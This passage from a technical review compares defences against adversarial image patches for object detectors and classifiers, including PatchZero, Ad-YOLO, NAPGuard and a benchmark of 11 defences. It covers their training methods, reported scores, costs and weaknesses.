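Xu and colleagues train the segmenter on an equal mixture of clean and attacked images, with patches of random size in random places. They use the same loss that Zhao and colleagues used for PSPNet. Its main term is the cross-entropy between the network's final labels and the true ones. An auxiliary term is the cross-entropy for labels that an extra branch predicts from an intermediate layer, which makes a deep network easier to train. Zhao and colleagues gave this term a weight of 0.4 and discarded the branch after training. On their scene-labelling benchmark,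 adding the auxiliary term raised the mean IoU from 35.8% to 37.2%. Xu and colleagues mention two auxiliary terms but don't describe the second, so anyone rebuilding PatchZero would have to guess it.

The two stages differ in how the attacked images are made. The first stage uses the ordinary non-adaptive attack on the base model. Once the segmenter's training on these patches begins to converge, the second stage starts. Let $D_\theta$ stand for the whole cleaning step, which masks and fills the image using a segmenter with weights θ. The attacker now looks for a patch that still harms the base model after cleaning:

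$$\hat{P} = \arg\max_P \; \mathcal{L}\big(h(D_\theta(A(x,l,P)));\, y\big)$$

Every training step changes θ, so Xu and colleagues generate new patches at every step instead of preparing a fixed set in advance. The segmenter then learns to label the new patches correctly. The base model's loss determines which patches the segmenter trains on, but the segmenter's own loss still measures only how well it labels pixels.

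It might seem simpler to begin with the stronger, second-stage attack. Xu and colleagues say that this causes trouble because an untrained segmenter produces random gradients, which mislead the attack. Differentiating the fill equation shows how. Let $g_i$ be the effect on the base model's loss of a small change to pixel *i* of the cleaned image. The effect of changing pixel *j* of the attacked image is then

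$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial x_j} = g_j\,(1 - M_j) \;+\; \sum_i g_i\,(\bar{x} - x_i)\,\frac{\partial M_i}{\partial x_j}$$

The first term is the direct route, in which a change to pixel *j* reaches the base model if that pixel is not masked. The sum is the indirect route, in which changing pixel *j* alters the mask and so hides or reveals other pixels. The attacker calculates the sum with the sigmoid approximation described earlier.

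An untrained segmenter spoils both routes. Its mask is unrelated to the patch's location, so it blocks the direct route at arbitrary pixels, and the indirect route points towards changes that would flip those arbitrary labels. The attacker may therefore spend many steps exploiting quirks in the segmenter's initial weights that the next few updates will probably remove. The resulting patches are poor examples of what a real attacker would produce.

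In the first stage, the gradients come only from the base model, which is already fully trained, so the patches are effective from the start. By the time the second stage begins, the segmenter marks most patches correctly. *M* is then 1 over nearly the whole patch, so changing the patch's pixels has little direct effect on the base model. The attacker can make progress only by changing pixels so that the segmenter stops marking them, and the segmenter still has to learn to catch these evasive patches.

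Xu and colleagues write that the two stages greatly speed up training, but they give no training times and report no run that starts with the second stage. Their explanation is plausible. Liu and colleagues also begin with patches made without regard to the segmenter, but they didn't measure the effect of skipping that step either.

### An arms race during training

In each round of the second stage, the attacker responds to the segmenter's latest weights, and the segmenter learns from the attacker's latest patches. Xu and colleagues found that after some number of rounds, the attacker could no longer make more damaging patches. They acknowledge that such a process need not settle, and one might expect the attacker to win because it always moves last.

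The patches started out like those of the non-adaptive attack and gradually became more granular. Those aimed at an object detector also became more structured, whereas the non-adaptive ones had looked almost random. Liu and colleagues saw a similar change when their attacker had to get past shape completion. PatchZero has no shape completion, so structured noise may be a common result of attacking a segmenter and detector together, although a handful of example images can't establish that.

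Unlike self adversarial training, this procedure uses the base model's loss, so the trainer needs the base model's gradients and the true boxes and classes for every attacked image. Each step of the second-stage attack also requires a forward and backward pass through both the detector and the segmenter. With 100 steps, the number used in the detection tests, every attacked image would need 100 such passes before each update to the segmenter's weights.

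The extra work makes training more realistic because the second-stage patches attack the segmenter and detector together, as an adaptive attacker would. The disadvantage is that the base model influences every patch in the training set.

### The 2022 result on PASCAL VOC

Xu and colleagues tested PatchZero for object detection on PASCAL VOC, which has 20 object classes. The base model was a Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone, trained on the 2007 and 2012 data and tested on the 2007 data. The attacker placed one 120×120 patch at a random position in each image and optimised it with 100 steps of projected gradient descent. The table gives the scores for the non-adaptive attack, with AP averaged over IoU thresholds in the first column.

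| Condition | AP | AP at 0.5 | AP at 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images, no defence | 49.2% | 76.4% | 52.6% |
| Clean images, PatchZero | 48.4% | 75.3% | 51.8% |
| Attacked images, no defence | 6.5% | 10.9% | 6.7% |
| Attacked images, JPEG compression | 30.0% | 48.1% | 32.3% |
| Attacked images, PatchZero | 41.5% | 66.1% | 43.8% |
| Attacked images, perfect mask | 43.0% | 68.8% | 44.4% |

PatchZero recovered 35.0 of the 42.7 points of AP that the attack removed. A perfect mask recovered 36.5 points, so the segmenter achieved 96% of the improvement possible with masking. The score was lower under adaptive attack.

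PatchZero lowered the score on clean images by 0.8 points, while Segment and Complete caused no drop on clean COCO images. Since the base model was unchanged, PatchZero must have masked parts of some clean images. The drop is small, but it would apply to most of the images a deployed system processes, since most would contain no patch.

The attack had a perturbation strength of 0.3, meaning that it could change each pixel by at most 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The patch therefore heavily distorted the picture beneath it but, unlike an opaque sticker, could leave some of it visible. Liu and colleagues let their attacker choose any pixel value. The 0.3 limit makes the patch less conspicuous, which could make the segmenter's task harder, but it also restricts the attacker.

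The attack's step size was 0.1, so it could push a pixel to its limit in three steps and then adjust it only coarsely. Smaller steps might have produced a stronger patch, although the undefended score was already 6.5% and could not have fallen much further. JPEG compression, which is not designed to target patches, recovered more than half of the lost score. This suggests the attack depended partly on fine detail that compression destroys.

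The training and test patches also came from the same kind of attack on the same base model, so 41.5% measures performance under conditions like those in training. The result cannot be ranked against Segment and Complete's 45.0%, which is mAP at 0.5 on a different dataset. Xu and colleagues say they could not compare the two methods directly because the code for Segment and Complete was not yet available.

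Independent tests of PatchZero are scarce. Zheng and colleagues' benchmark of 11 defences does not include it. *Reinforced Embodied Active Defense* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) retested it on images from a 3D generative model, using a segmenter trained without adversarial examples. AP stayed above 80% against three types of patch but was 28.7% against an adversarial camouflage pattern, compared with 28.4% without any defence.

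### How accurate the mask was

Xu and colleagues measured how accurately PatchZero masks patches on RESISC-45, a set of 256×256 aerial photographs for scene classification. The attacker used square patches covering 9% of each image, or about 77×77 pixels. Under non-adaptive attack, the mask covered 99.8% of patch pixels (recall), with a precision of 99.1%. Under adaptive attack, recall fell to 98.8% and precision did not change.

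For a patch of this size, 99.8% recall leaves about 12 pixels uncovered and 98.8% leaves about 71. The patch's outermost ring of pixels contains 304, so even 71 is only about a quarter of that ring. Xu and colleagues nevertheless observed that these leftover pixels, especially at the border, could affect the base model's accuracy.

The figures probably describe the mask before dilation. Widening a perfect 77×77 mask by one pixel on each side would add 312 clean pixels and reduce precision to 95%. If so, the mask that the defence applied covered more of the patch than the reported recall implies, but also more of the surrounding scene.

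On clean aerial photographs from RESISC-45, the segmenter's false positive rate was about five in a million. If that is a rate per pixel, it wrongly marked about one pixel in every three images. There are no pixel-level figures for PASCAL VOC, but the segmenter for that dataset seems to have made more false marks, given the 0.8 points lost on clean images. Aerial photographs of 45 kinds of scene are probably more uniform than everyday pictures of people, animals and furniture, so accuracy on RESISC-45 may not predict well how accurate a segmenter will be in front of an object detector.

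### Three ways it failed

Xu and colleagues describe three common failures and illustrate each with an image, but they don't count how often each occurred. In one, the segmenter misses the patch altogether, and dilation can't help because there is no mask to widen. The patch in their example has a texture that resembles the background, so the assumption behind the method doesn't hold.

The mask can also be incomplete, leaving adversarial pixels exposed at the border. In the example, a video classifier confused tai chi with playing with a yo-yo. Dilating the mask reduces this problem, and dilating it more would reduce it further but erase more of the image.

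PatchZero can still fail when the patch lies on top of the main object, even if the mask is perfect. In one such video, the classifier confused blow-drying hair with cutting it.

The PASCAL VOC scores show roughly how much each failure matters. Under non-adaptive attack, PatchZero scored 7.7 points below the clean, undefended score. A perfect mask scored 6.2 points below it, so about four fifths of the remaining loss would persist even if the segmenter made no mistakes. The most likely cause is hidden objects, perhaps with false detections triggered by the filled rectangle. Missed patches, exposed borders and wrongly masked scenery together account for only about 1.5 points.

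A better segmenter could therefore have improved the results only slightly in this test. Reconstructing the masked area, which Liu and colleagues suggest for faint patches, might have improved them more.

### What it costs to run

Xu and colleagues timed PatchZero in front of an image classifier, using one Nvidia 2080 Ti graphics card and the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet. The classifier, a ResNet-50, took 8 minutes alone (9.6 milliseconds per image) and 12 minutes with PatchZero (14.4 milliseconds per image). Adding PatchZero raised memory use from 1.96 to 3.33 gigabytes and the number of weights from 25.5 million to 72.2 million, so the segmenter has nearly twice as many weights as the classifier.

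The 50% increase in time may understate the added computation. The segmenter contains a ResNet-50 of its own and keeps its feature maps at a fairly high resolution, so adding it should at least double the work. Much of the original 8 minutes was probably spent loading images, which takes equally long with or without a defence. Xu and colleagues did not publish a timing for object detection.

PatchZero was still about 63 times as fast as PatchCleanser, which took 758 minutes on the same images. PatchCleanser is a defence for classifiers that covers different parts of the image in turn and compares the resulting predictions. Yang and colleagues attribute the slow inference of Segment and Complete to rule-based processing on the CPU, whereas the only rule PatchZero applies to its mask after thresholding is the dilation.

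## Can a patch be found with a bounding box instead of a pixel mask?

Segment and Complete and PatchZero label individual pixels. But a patch taped to someone's shirt is also an object, so an object detector can locate it with a bounding box. Ad-YOLO does this by adding "patch" to the classes that the protected detector recognises. NAPGuard leaves the protected detector unchanged and runs a second detector before it, with "patch" as its only class.

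### A patch class inside YOLO

*Adversarial YOLO* (Ji, Feng and colleagues, 2021) changes only the last layer of YOLOv2, adding a "patch" class to the class probabilities it outputs for each box. On PASCAL VOC, each box then has 21 class probabilities instead of 20, so detection takes almost no extra time.

Ad-YOLO relies on YOLOv2's ability to detect two objects whose boxes overlap, because the wearer's box surrounds the patch. Its training images include people wearing patches, labelled both "person" and "patch", and the network learns to detect the person despite the patch. In its original form, Ad-YOLO uses the patch box as a warning and does not mask the patch.

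This makes Ad-YOLO a form of adversarial training with an extra label, and it's unclear how much the label contributes. Ji and colleagues compared it with three detectors retrained on attacked images without a patch class. When they attacked each detector with patches made against it, the best of the three reached 61.65% AP on people and Ad-YOLO reached 80.31%. But Ad-YOLO had also been trained on patches made against that best detector, which the detector hadn't been trained on, so the wider range of patches may explain part of the gap.

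### Where Ad-YOLO's training patches come from

Ji and colleagues made their patches with an attack by Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé. It adjusts the patch to minimise

$$J = \alpha J_{\text{nps}} + \beta J_{\text{tv}} + J_{\text{obj}}$$

The first term of the loss penalises colours that a printer cannot reproduce, and the second penalises abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. The third is the objectness score that YOLOv2 gives to people, so lowering it hides them from the detector. The resulting patches are smoother than the unconstrained squares in Segment and Complete's training set.

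Patches made against a single detector tend to look alike, so Ji and colleagues made theirs against four versions of YOLOv2. They attacked an ordinary YOLOv2 first, pasted the resulting patches into photographs of people from the INRIA dataset, and retrained YOLOv2 on those photographs. They repeated this process twice to get the other two versions. They ran five attacks on each version, with different starting patterns, and saved ten patches at regular intervals during each attack. They used 160 of the 200 patches for training and 40 for testing. Since the patches came from only 20 attacks, some test patches may be earlier or later versions of training patches, unless the split kept all patches from the same attack together.

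Ji and colleagues then trained Ad-YOLO on PASCAL VOC, INRIA and the patched INRIA images. The patches were fixed and none was optimised against Ad-YOLO, whereas Segment and Complete and PatchZero both generate new patches as their segmenters change. Ji and colleagues say their method takes the same amount of computation as normal training, but this leaves out most of the preparation. By their timings, retraining the three detectors took 48 GPU-days and the attacks about 20 more, compared with 16 for Ad-YOLO.

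### A separate detector for natural-looking patches

Ad-YOLO's training set contained no naturalistic patches, which *NAPGuard* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) aims to detect. Wu and colleagues started with YOLOv5, reduced it to a single "patch" class and trained it on their own dataset of attacked images. This base detector reached 76.84% AP at an IoU threshold of 0.5 for locating patches across the whole test set. Their rebuilt Ad-YOLO, which used YOLOv5 with 80 ordinary classes plus "patch", reached 54.88%. They think learning the other classes made it harder for the network to learn what a patch looks like.

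NAPGuard changes both how the base detector is trained and how it runs. Both changes are based on a distinction between "aggressive features", which cause a model's errors, and "natural features", which make a patch look ordinary. Wu and colleagues assume that aggressive features lie mainly in high frequencies, the fine detail that changes from one pixel to the next. In their measurements, the fine detail of images with naturalistic patches was closer to that of clean images. A detector trained mostly on garish patches might therefore learn to detect regions with far more fine detail than their surroundings, and miss a patch that blends in.

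The training change, aggressive feature aligned learning, sharpens the whole image so that the patch stands out less. It uses the Laplacian, ∇², which measures how far a pixel differs from its neighbours:

$$G(x) = x - \nabla^2 x$$

In a flat area, the Laplacian is zero and nothing changes. With the common four-neighbour version, a pixel of 0.6 surrounded by pixels of 0.5 becomes 1.0. The detector then trains on the original and the sharpened image together, minimising

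$$(1-\alpha)\,L_d(x) + \alpha\,L_d(G(x)) + \beta\,\lVert F(x) - F(G(x)) \rVert^2$$

Here *L*<sub>d</sub> is the usual detection loss and *F* is the feature map from the detector's backbone, the layers that process the image before any boxes are predicted. Wu and colleagues set α to 0.4 and β to 10. The first two terms train the detector to find the patch in each version. The last term, the pattern alignment loss, makes the two feature maps more similar, so that the backbone represents a patch in much the same way whether or not its surroundings are detailed.

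The supplement to *NAPGuard* (2024) gives results for each term separately. The table shows AP at 0.5 for locating patches. LAP patches are naturalistic pictures such as flowers, and AdvTshirt is a conventional patch designed for clothing.

| Version | All test patches | LAP | AdvTshirt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base detector | 76.84% | 36.23% | 42.07% |
| With alignment loss only | 88.71% | 67.93% | 83.70% |
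| With sharpened-image loss only | 84.94% | 52.44% | 57.34% |
| With both losses | 91.89% | 86.13% | 65.95% |
| Full NAPGuard | 92.24% | 86.07% | 69.53% |

Together, the losses work best overall, but on AdvTshirt they do much worse than the alignment loss alone. Wu and colleagues don't explain this drop.

### Blurring the image before the search

The last row of the table adds natural feature suppressed inference, which alters each image before the trained detector searches it. A Fourier transform splits the image into frequencies, and a filter keeps only patterns that repeat every four pixels or more. The method converts the result back into an image and selects pixels above a threshold:

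$$\tau = \mu + 2\sigma$$

where μ and σ are the filtered image's mean and standard deviation. It then blurs the selected areas of the original with a 3×3 kernel, which comes close to averaging each pixel with its eight neighbours. Everything else stays sharp.

Wu and colleagues describe the selected areas as rich in natural features, but the published rule selects them by brightness. For example, if the mean is 0.45 and the standard deviation is 0.25, the threshold is 0.95, so only nearly white areas qualify and a dark picture of a dog would not be blurred.

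This may be why the step adds only 0.35 points overall, with or without the training change. Almost all of NAPGuard's improvement therefore comes from training. Wu and colleagues also tried a version that blurs everything except areas of strong fine detail, and the full system scored slightly higher, at 92.76%.

Zheng and colleagues dispute the premise behind both steps. They measured the frequencies in several kinds of patch and found little difference in fine detail between naturalistic patches and the others. If they are right, the training change must work for another reason. Showing the detector a second, altered copy of every image may itself help, as this is a common way to make a network less dependent on the exact look of its training data. Wu and colleagues report no run that replaces sharpening with a different alteration, so their results can't distinguish between the two explanations.

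### The GAP dataset

Wu and colleagues trained and tested NAPGuard on GAP (generalized adversarial patch detection), a dataset they built because Ad-YOLO's patch dataset was not public. GAP contains 9,266 images, 5,617 for training and 3,649 for testing. Its 25 types of patch, 15 of them naturalistic, come from eight attack methods. The background photographs come from INRIA and from COCO images that contain people, all padded or resized to 416×416 pixels.

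The training set is much less varied than these totals suggest. According to the supplement, it contains only seven patch types. Five were made by an attack called T-SEA, and the other two are pictures of dogs. The supplement's counts imply that about 92% of the training images carry a T-SEA patch and only about 460 carry a dog picture. Wu and colleagues limited the variety partly on purpose, because they wanted most of the test patches to be unfamiliar.

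The test set has three levels of difficulty, based on how well the base detector found each type of patch. On the hardest level, NAPGuard scored 61.28 points above the base detector. That margin probably overstates NAPGuard's advantage, because the level consists of the patches that this base detector handled worst. Another detector could outscore it on these patches just by making different mistakes.

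GAP also has few images without patches, as *SpaNN* (2025) points out, so it is a poor test of false alarms. In a separate test on clean images, Zheng and colleagues found that NAPGuard lowered person AP by only 0.02 points.

### What a rectangle covers and what it misses

A box label consists of four numbers, while a pixel mask for a 416×416 image has 173,056 entries. The difference hardly matters for digital patches, because the program that pastes the patch can record either one. The program saved GAP's boxes this way, without human annotators. The difference does matter for photographs of printed patches, because someone has to draw the outlines by hand, as the annotators of APRICOT-Mask did. Ad-YOLO's training images also need boxes for the ordinary objects, because one network learns to detect both objects and patches.

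A bounding box takes less work to draw than a pixel mask, but it is less precise. A round patch fills about 79% of the smallest box around it, so masking the box also erases some of the scene at each corner. Masking the upright box around a tilted square patch erases more, because a third of the box is background at a tilt of 15 degrees and half of it is at 45 degrees. If the patch is on a person's chest, most of that background is the person the detector is supposed to find.

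A box can also be too small. At the usual IoU threshold of 0.5, a box that covers only half of the patch and nothing else counts as correct, even though it leaves the other half exposed. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) tested NAPGuard on driving scenes and found that it often drew too small a box or missed the patch altogether. NAPGuard's AP at the 0.5 threshold fell from 99.46% on INRIA to between 43% and 58% on four driving datasets.

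A bounding box has no holes, so if the detector recognises a patch from part of its texture and predicts the right size, the box covers the rest as well. Segment and Complete needs shape completion to get the same effect from an incomplete pixel mask.

The tests in *NAPGuard* seem to favour boxes heavily. On GAP, Segment and Complete scored 20.31% AP at locating patches and PatchZero scored 10.70%, both far below even the base detector. But the comparison was uneven. GAP has no pixel labels, so Wu and colleagues trained each segmenter on patches made with its original attacks, while the box detectors trained on GAP. Wu and colleagues also converted the masks to boxes for scoring, so a mask that covers 45% of a patch counts as a complete miss, even though it may have weakened the attack. Zheng and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring the overlap between masks directly.

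Zheng and colleagues' supplement also contains a fairer comparison, for which they retrained Segment and Complete on GAP. They measured how well the protected detector found people when attacked with two patch types absent from the training data. Against AdvCloak patches, the detector reached 63.19% AP with the retrained segmenter and 52.21% with NAPGuard. Against AdvTshirt, NAPGuard did better, with 50.21% to the segmenter's 45.06%. After both had trained on a larger dataset, NAPGuard led by about two points on AdvCloak and six on AdvTshirt. Two patch types are too few to settle which method is better, but the choice of training data clearly accounts for much of the gap that Wu and colleagues reported.

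### Turning a box into a filled region

To convert a box into a mask, the defence marks every pixel inside the predicted patch box, then fills the marked area as before. Wu and colleagues set the pixels inside NAPGuard's boxes to zero and run an ordinary YOLOv5 on the masked image.

Zheng and colleagues do the same with Ad-YOLO. They discard its other detections, fill its patch boxes and pass the image to the detector under test. Ji and colleagues did not design Ad-YOLO for this purpose, and it loses its speed advantage because a second network has to run after it.

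How the masked area is filled seems to matter little. When Zheng and colleagues compared fills across nine defences, finding the patch mattered much more than the choice of fill. Black did somewhat better than grey, and reconstructing the hidden area helped some defences but not others.

### What ties each design to a detector or a class

Ad-YOLO in its original form protects only the network that contains it. To protect another detector, a developer would have to change that detector's last layer and retrain it. *Robust Object Detection Under Adversarial Patch Attacks* applies the idea to YOLOv5x for use on mobile robots, where a patch changes in size, position and orientation as the robot moves. This required an additional patch detection layer and a new training set.

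The training patches also tie Ad-YOLO to one class. Its network recognises 20 kinds of object, but Ji and colleagues attacked only people and pasted patches only onto people, so their results don't show whether Ad-YOLO would still find a car with a patch on its door.

NAPGuard can run before any object detector because it doesn't need the detector's weights or gradients. Zheng and colleagues tested it with 11 models. But every patch in GAP, its training dataset, comes from an attack on person detection, and most of the training images carry patches made against five versions of YOLO. A patch meant to hide a traffic sign could differ from these in both texture and surroundings.

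NAPGuard's architecture also affects how well its method works. Wu and colleagues repeated the training with YOLOv3 and with YOLOv3-tiny, a much smaller network. Average AP on naturalistic patches rose by 15.79 points for YOLOv3 but by only 2.61 for the tiny version, which they attribute to its limited capacity. On AdvTexture, a conventional patch, the tiny version's AP fell from 56.48% to 45.29%. Small networks are attractive for a defence that has to process every image, so this limits how little compute NAPGuard can use.

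## How well do these defences work, even when the attacker knows about them?

Most of the results so far come from the people who built each defence, and they chose their own datasets, patches and measures. The benchmark that Zheng and colleagues presented at the computer vision conference ICCV in 2025 allows a fairer comparison because it runs many defences against the same patches. It also includes attackers who know about the defence, and its results for these attackers contradict those that Liu and colleagues reported for Segment and Complete.

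### One test for 11 defences

The benchmark covers 11 defences, 13 attacks and 11 detectors. Zheng and colleagues ran eight of the attacks against every detector, which gave 88 patches, and the other five against one or two detectors each, which gave six more. They pasted each of the 94 patches into 1,000 images to make the 94,000-image APDE (Adversarial Patch Defense Evaluation) dataset. It has far fewer distinct scenes than images, because the hiding patches share the same 1,000 photographs of people, drawn at random from the INRIA and COCO test sets.

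The patches are universal. To make each one, Zheng and colleagues look for the patch δ that minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathcal{L}(f(A(x,\delta,t)),\,y)\big] + \lambda L_{tv}(\delta)$$

Here *f* is the detector, and *A* pastes the patch into photograph *x* after a random change *t*, such as a rotation. In a hiding attack, the loss is typically the detector's confidence that a person is there. The last term is a smoothness penalty, like the one in the attack that produced Ad-YOLO's training patches. Every labelled person in a photograph gets a copy of the patch, and the score is AP for people at an IoU threshold of 0.5. The results may not apply to cars or traffic signs.

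Some of the defences in the benchmark differ from their original versions. Zheng and colleagues filled the masked areas the same way for every defence, so "local gradient smoothing" here means the original filter's method of finding patches without its smoothing step. They used the published weights for Segment and Complete, so its scores measure the model that Liu and colleagues trained rather than the best model the method could produce.

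### Scores on attacked and clean images

The benchmark also includes several defences that don't learn from example patches. PAD uses a general-purpose segmentation network to find regions that don't fit the scene. NutNet flags regions that a network trained on clean images can't reproduce. Zmask looks for abnormally strong activity inside a network, and Jedi looks for areas of high entropy, where pixel values are hard to predict. DIFFender uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to locate and repaint the patch.

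The table gives Zheng and colleagues' results for hiding attacks, with the average over all detectors and the lowest score for any combination of attack and detector. All the attacks are non-adaptive.

| Defence | Average AP, attacked | Lowest AP, attacked | Average AP, clean | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.74% | not given | 92.70% | none |
| DIFFender | 56.23% | 11.98% | 86.55% | 12 s |
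| Zmask | 56.71% | 6.43% | 90.99% | 417 ms |
| Jedi | 58.85% | 18.96% | 87.86% | 3.4 s |
| Segment and Complete | 60.88% | 20.62% | 92.70% | 44 ms |
| Ad-YOLO | 63.12% | 26.59% | 92.69% | 62 ms |
| Local gradient smoothing | 71.58% | 29.55% | 86.64% | 832 ms |
| NAPGuard | 75.94% | 46.93% | 92.68% | 459 ms |
| PAD | 76.12% | 40.99% | 91.41% | about 30 s |
| NutNet | 76.53% | 55.79% | 89.41% | 71 ms |

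The patches lowered AP by 62 points. NutNet recovered about three quarters of that loss and Segment and Complete about half. In its developers' own test on COCO, Segment and Complete had recovered 88% of the lost AP. Zheng and colleagues report no result for a perfect mask, so we can't tell from the benchmark how much of the remaining loss was avoidable.

Only 0.6 points separate the top three defences, which is too little to rank them. NAPGuard had the highest average on five of the 11 detectors, NutNet on four and PAD on two. NAPGuard may also have had an advantage, because three of the eight attacks used on every detector are variants of T-SEA, the attack used to make about 92% of NAPGuard's training images.

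The defences differ more in their lowest scores, which matter because an attacker can try several patches and keep the one that works best. For eight of the nine defences, the lowest score came on DDETR, a transformer-based detector that averaged only 4.56% without a defence. NutNet's lowest score was 55.79%, nearly nine points above NAPGuard's and 35 above Segment and Complete's.

However, NutNet also lowers scores on images without a patch, by 3.3 points, while Zheng and colleagues measured almost no loss for Segment and Complete, Ad-YOLO and NAPGuard. YOLOv7 was the detector that best withstood the patches, and its average score under attack was slightly lower with NutNet (63.66%) than without any defence (65.14%).

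As a rough estimate, if AP simply averaged across images, NutNet would outperform NAPGuard overall only when more than about 85% of the images contained a patch. Using the lowest scores instead of the averages lowers that threshold to about 27%. NAPGuard would therefore give better overall detection where patches are rare, while NutNet would leave a determined attacker fewer weak points.

Some of the other defences are too slow for live video. A camera that takes 25 pictures a second leaves 40 milliseconds for each one, and the detector needs part of that time. Segment and Complete comes closest to this limit, although Yang and colleagues had singled it out for slow inference. PAD would process about two images a minute.

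The ranking for appearing attacks is similar in some respects. In the benchmark's supplement, Zheng and colleagues placed a patch made to look like a person to YOLOv2 in photographs without people, so a lower AP is better. PAD and NutNet reduced AP to zero on all six detectors, and NAPGuard reduced it to about 1% or less. Segment and Complete reduced it from 35.43% to 18.23% on YOLOv2 but slightly raised it on YOLOv3. Ad-YOLO made almost no difference on YOLOv2 and raised AP on the other five. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to Ad-YOLO being trained on ordinary objects as well as patches, which leads it to label this patch "person" instead of "patch".

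### Why better masks can restore fewer detections

Wu and colleagues judged NAPGuard by how accurately it located patches. Zheng and colleagues tested whether that accuracy predicts how well a defence protects the detector. They measured the overlap between predicted and true masks in two ways:

$$\text{SmIoU} = \frac{\sum_n TP_n}{\sum_n (TP_n + FP_n + FN_n)}, \qquad \text{NmIoU} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_n \frac{TP_n}{TP_n + FP_n + FN_n}$$

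For image *n*, *TP* counts the patch pixels the mask covers, *FP* the clean pixels it covers, and *FN* the patch pixels it misses. SmIoU pools the pixels of all *N* images, so large patches dominate it, while NmIoU gives each image equal weight. Suppose the IoU is 9,000/10,000 on an image with a large patch and 100/1,000 on an image with a small one. SmIoU is then 0.83 and NmIoU is 0.50.

NAPGuard had by far the best overlap, but NutNet had the lowest attack success rate and the highest average AP with only middling overlap. Zheng and colleagues conclude that AP on the attacked objects is the better measure of a defence. This is close to true by definition, since a defence is meant to restore those detections, but the result does count against ranking defences by how well they locate patches.

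A mask with a higher IoU can leave more of the attack in place. Suppose a person wears a 60×60 patch (3,600 pixels) on their chest. A tight mask that covers three quarters of the patch and nothing else has an IoU of 0.75, but a strip of 900 adversarial pixels still reaches the detector. A loose 120×120 mask that covers the whole patch and 10,800 clean pixels around it removes the attack completely, although its IoU is only 0.25.

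Whether the loose mask works better depends on where the extra pixels fall. The detector loses little if they are mostly wall, but if they cover the person's head and legs, there may be too little left to recognise. IoU doesn't distinguish between these cases, and it counts a missed adversarial pixel and a wrongly masked wall pixel as equally bad.

In the benchmark, defences with similar overlap scores (SmIoU) differed widely in how well they protected the detector. Segment and Complete, PAD and NutNet all had an SmIoU of about 21% against AdvPatch, the attack by Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé that supplied Ad-YOLO's training patches. The protected detectors' AP on people was 52.37% with Segment and Complete, 68.36% with PAD and 72.32% with NutNet. NAPGuard's SmIoU was three times as high, at 65.18%, but its AP was only two points above NutNet's.

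Zheng and colleagues' example masks may explain part of this difference. Segment and Complete tends to draw small masks that stay within the patch, like the tight mask above, while PAD often marks background as well. Better overlap can still help. NAPGuard had both the best overlap and the highest AP against AdvPatch and T-SEA. Against TC-EGA, which generates adversarial clothing textures, NAPGuard again had the best overlap, but NutNet had the highest AP by 12 points.

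Zheng and colleagues also propose using the two overlap measures to diagnose excessive masking, reasoning that a defence tends to mark large areas of background if its SmIoU is lower than its NmIoU, as PAD's is. NutNet passes this test because its SmIoU is higher than its NmIoU. But their supplement describes NutNet as prone to mistaking background for a patch, which fits its loss on clean images. The diagnostic is therefore unreliable for at least one of the best defences in the benchmark.

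### What to put where the patch was

The choice of fill made little difference in the benchmark, but Zheng and colleagues found that black worked slightly better than grey, which is unexpected. PatchZero uses the average colour because normalisation turns it into zero. Mid-grey is close to the average of most photographs, so by that reasoning it should beat black.

One possible explanation is that not every detector subtracts the average. Five of the 11 detectors are versions of YOLO, and YOLO models commonly just rescale pixel values to between 0 and 1, in which case black enters as zero. Zheng and colleagues don't break the comparison down by detector, so this is a guess.

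A more thorough alternative avoids leaving a blank area. In *DisPatch*, Ma, Aldeen and colleagues (2025) argue that removing everything a patch finder marks will sometimes delete harmless parts of the scene. Their defence redraws the entire image with a diffusion model, in two passes that each replace alternate squares of a checkerboard. It then sorts the redrawn pixels into two groups, according to whether they differ a lot or a little from the original, and copies only the high-difference group into the original image.

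Because the sorting always produces two groups, DisPatch replaces part of almost every image, including clean ones. The detector must therefore be able to recognise the redrawn content. In their own tests, Ma and colleagues report 89.3% mAP at 0.5 against hiding attacks. This figure isn't comparable with the benchmark, which doesn't include DisPatch. They assume that the defender can train the diffusion model on the same images as the detector.

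### Tests with printed patches

Zheng and colleagues took 540 photographs of their 30 printed patch types with a phone, at three, six and nine metres, under five levels of light and from angles across a half circle. That is an average of 18 per patch type, so very few photographs show any one combination of distance, light and angle.

The defences did worst when the camera was within about 30 degrees of straight on, where AP was 30–50% lower than at other angles. The patch looks least distorted from these angles, so the attack is probably strongest there. Brighter light weakened the attacks and improved the defences' results.

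In general, the defences that did well on digital patches also did well on printed ones. In Zheng and colleagues' example photographs, both NAPGuard and local gradient smoothing removed the patch. PAD was an exception, because it found the printed patches but often marked the people as patches too. Several defences with lower digital scores did better than PAD on printed patches. A method that looks for regions unlike their surroundings could easily make this mistake, since a person also stands out from a wall or pavement.

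### What changes when the attacker targets the defence

The printed patches also seem to have been non-adaptive. The table compares results under non-adaptive and adaptive attacks, using the figures that Liu and colleagues and Xu and colleagues report for their own defences. The last two rows are image classification tests, scored by accuracy.

| Defence and test | No defence | Non-adaptive attack | Adaptive attack |
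|---|---|---|---|
| Segment and Complete, COCO, 100×100 patch, mAP at 0.5 | 14.4% | 45.0% | 44.0% |
| Segment and Complete, xView, 100×100 patch, mAP at 0.5 | 5.3% | 23.2% | 22.1% |
| PatchZero, PASCAL VOC, 120×120 patch, averaged AP | 6.5% | 41.5% | 35.1% |
| PatchZero, RESISC-45, patch covering 9% of the image | 1.7% | 85.0% | 76.4% |
| PatchZero, ImageNet, patch covering 2% of the image | 14.4% | 75.6% | 55.5% |

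Segment and Complete's one-point drop on COCO is not much larger than the variation between repeated runs, which had standard deviations of 0.6 and 0.3 points. Such a small drop could mean that the defence is robust or that the attack was weak.

Some evidence suggests that the adaptive attacks of Liu and colleagues were not weak. The attacks broke other defences, including Liu and colleagues' own U-Net before self adversarial training. Liu and colleagues also tried three ways of approximating gradients through shape completion and kept the strongest, which was the simplest. However, they designed both the defence and all three approximations, and Xu and colleagues questioned how they handled the segmenter's threshold.

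PatchZero lost more performance than Segment and Complete in every test, and it lost the most on ImageNet. Xu and colleagues think ImageNet is harder to defend than RESISC-45 because its images are much more varied. The datasets, tasks and attacks all differ, so PatchZero's larger losses don't show that it is weaker than Segment and Complete.

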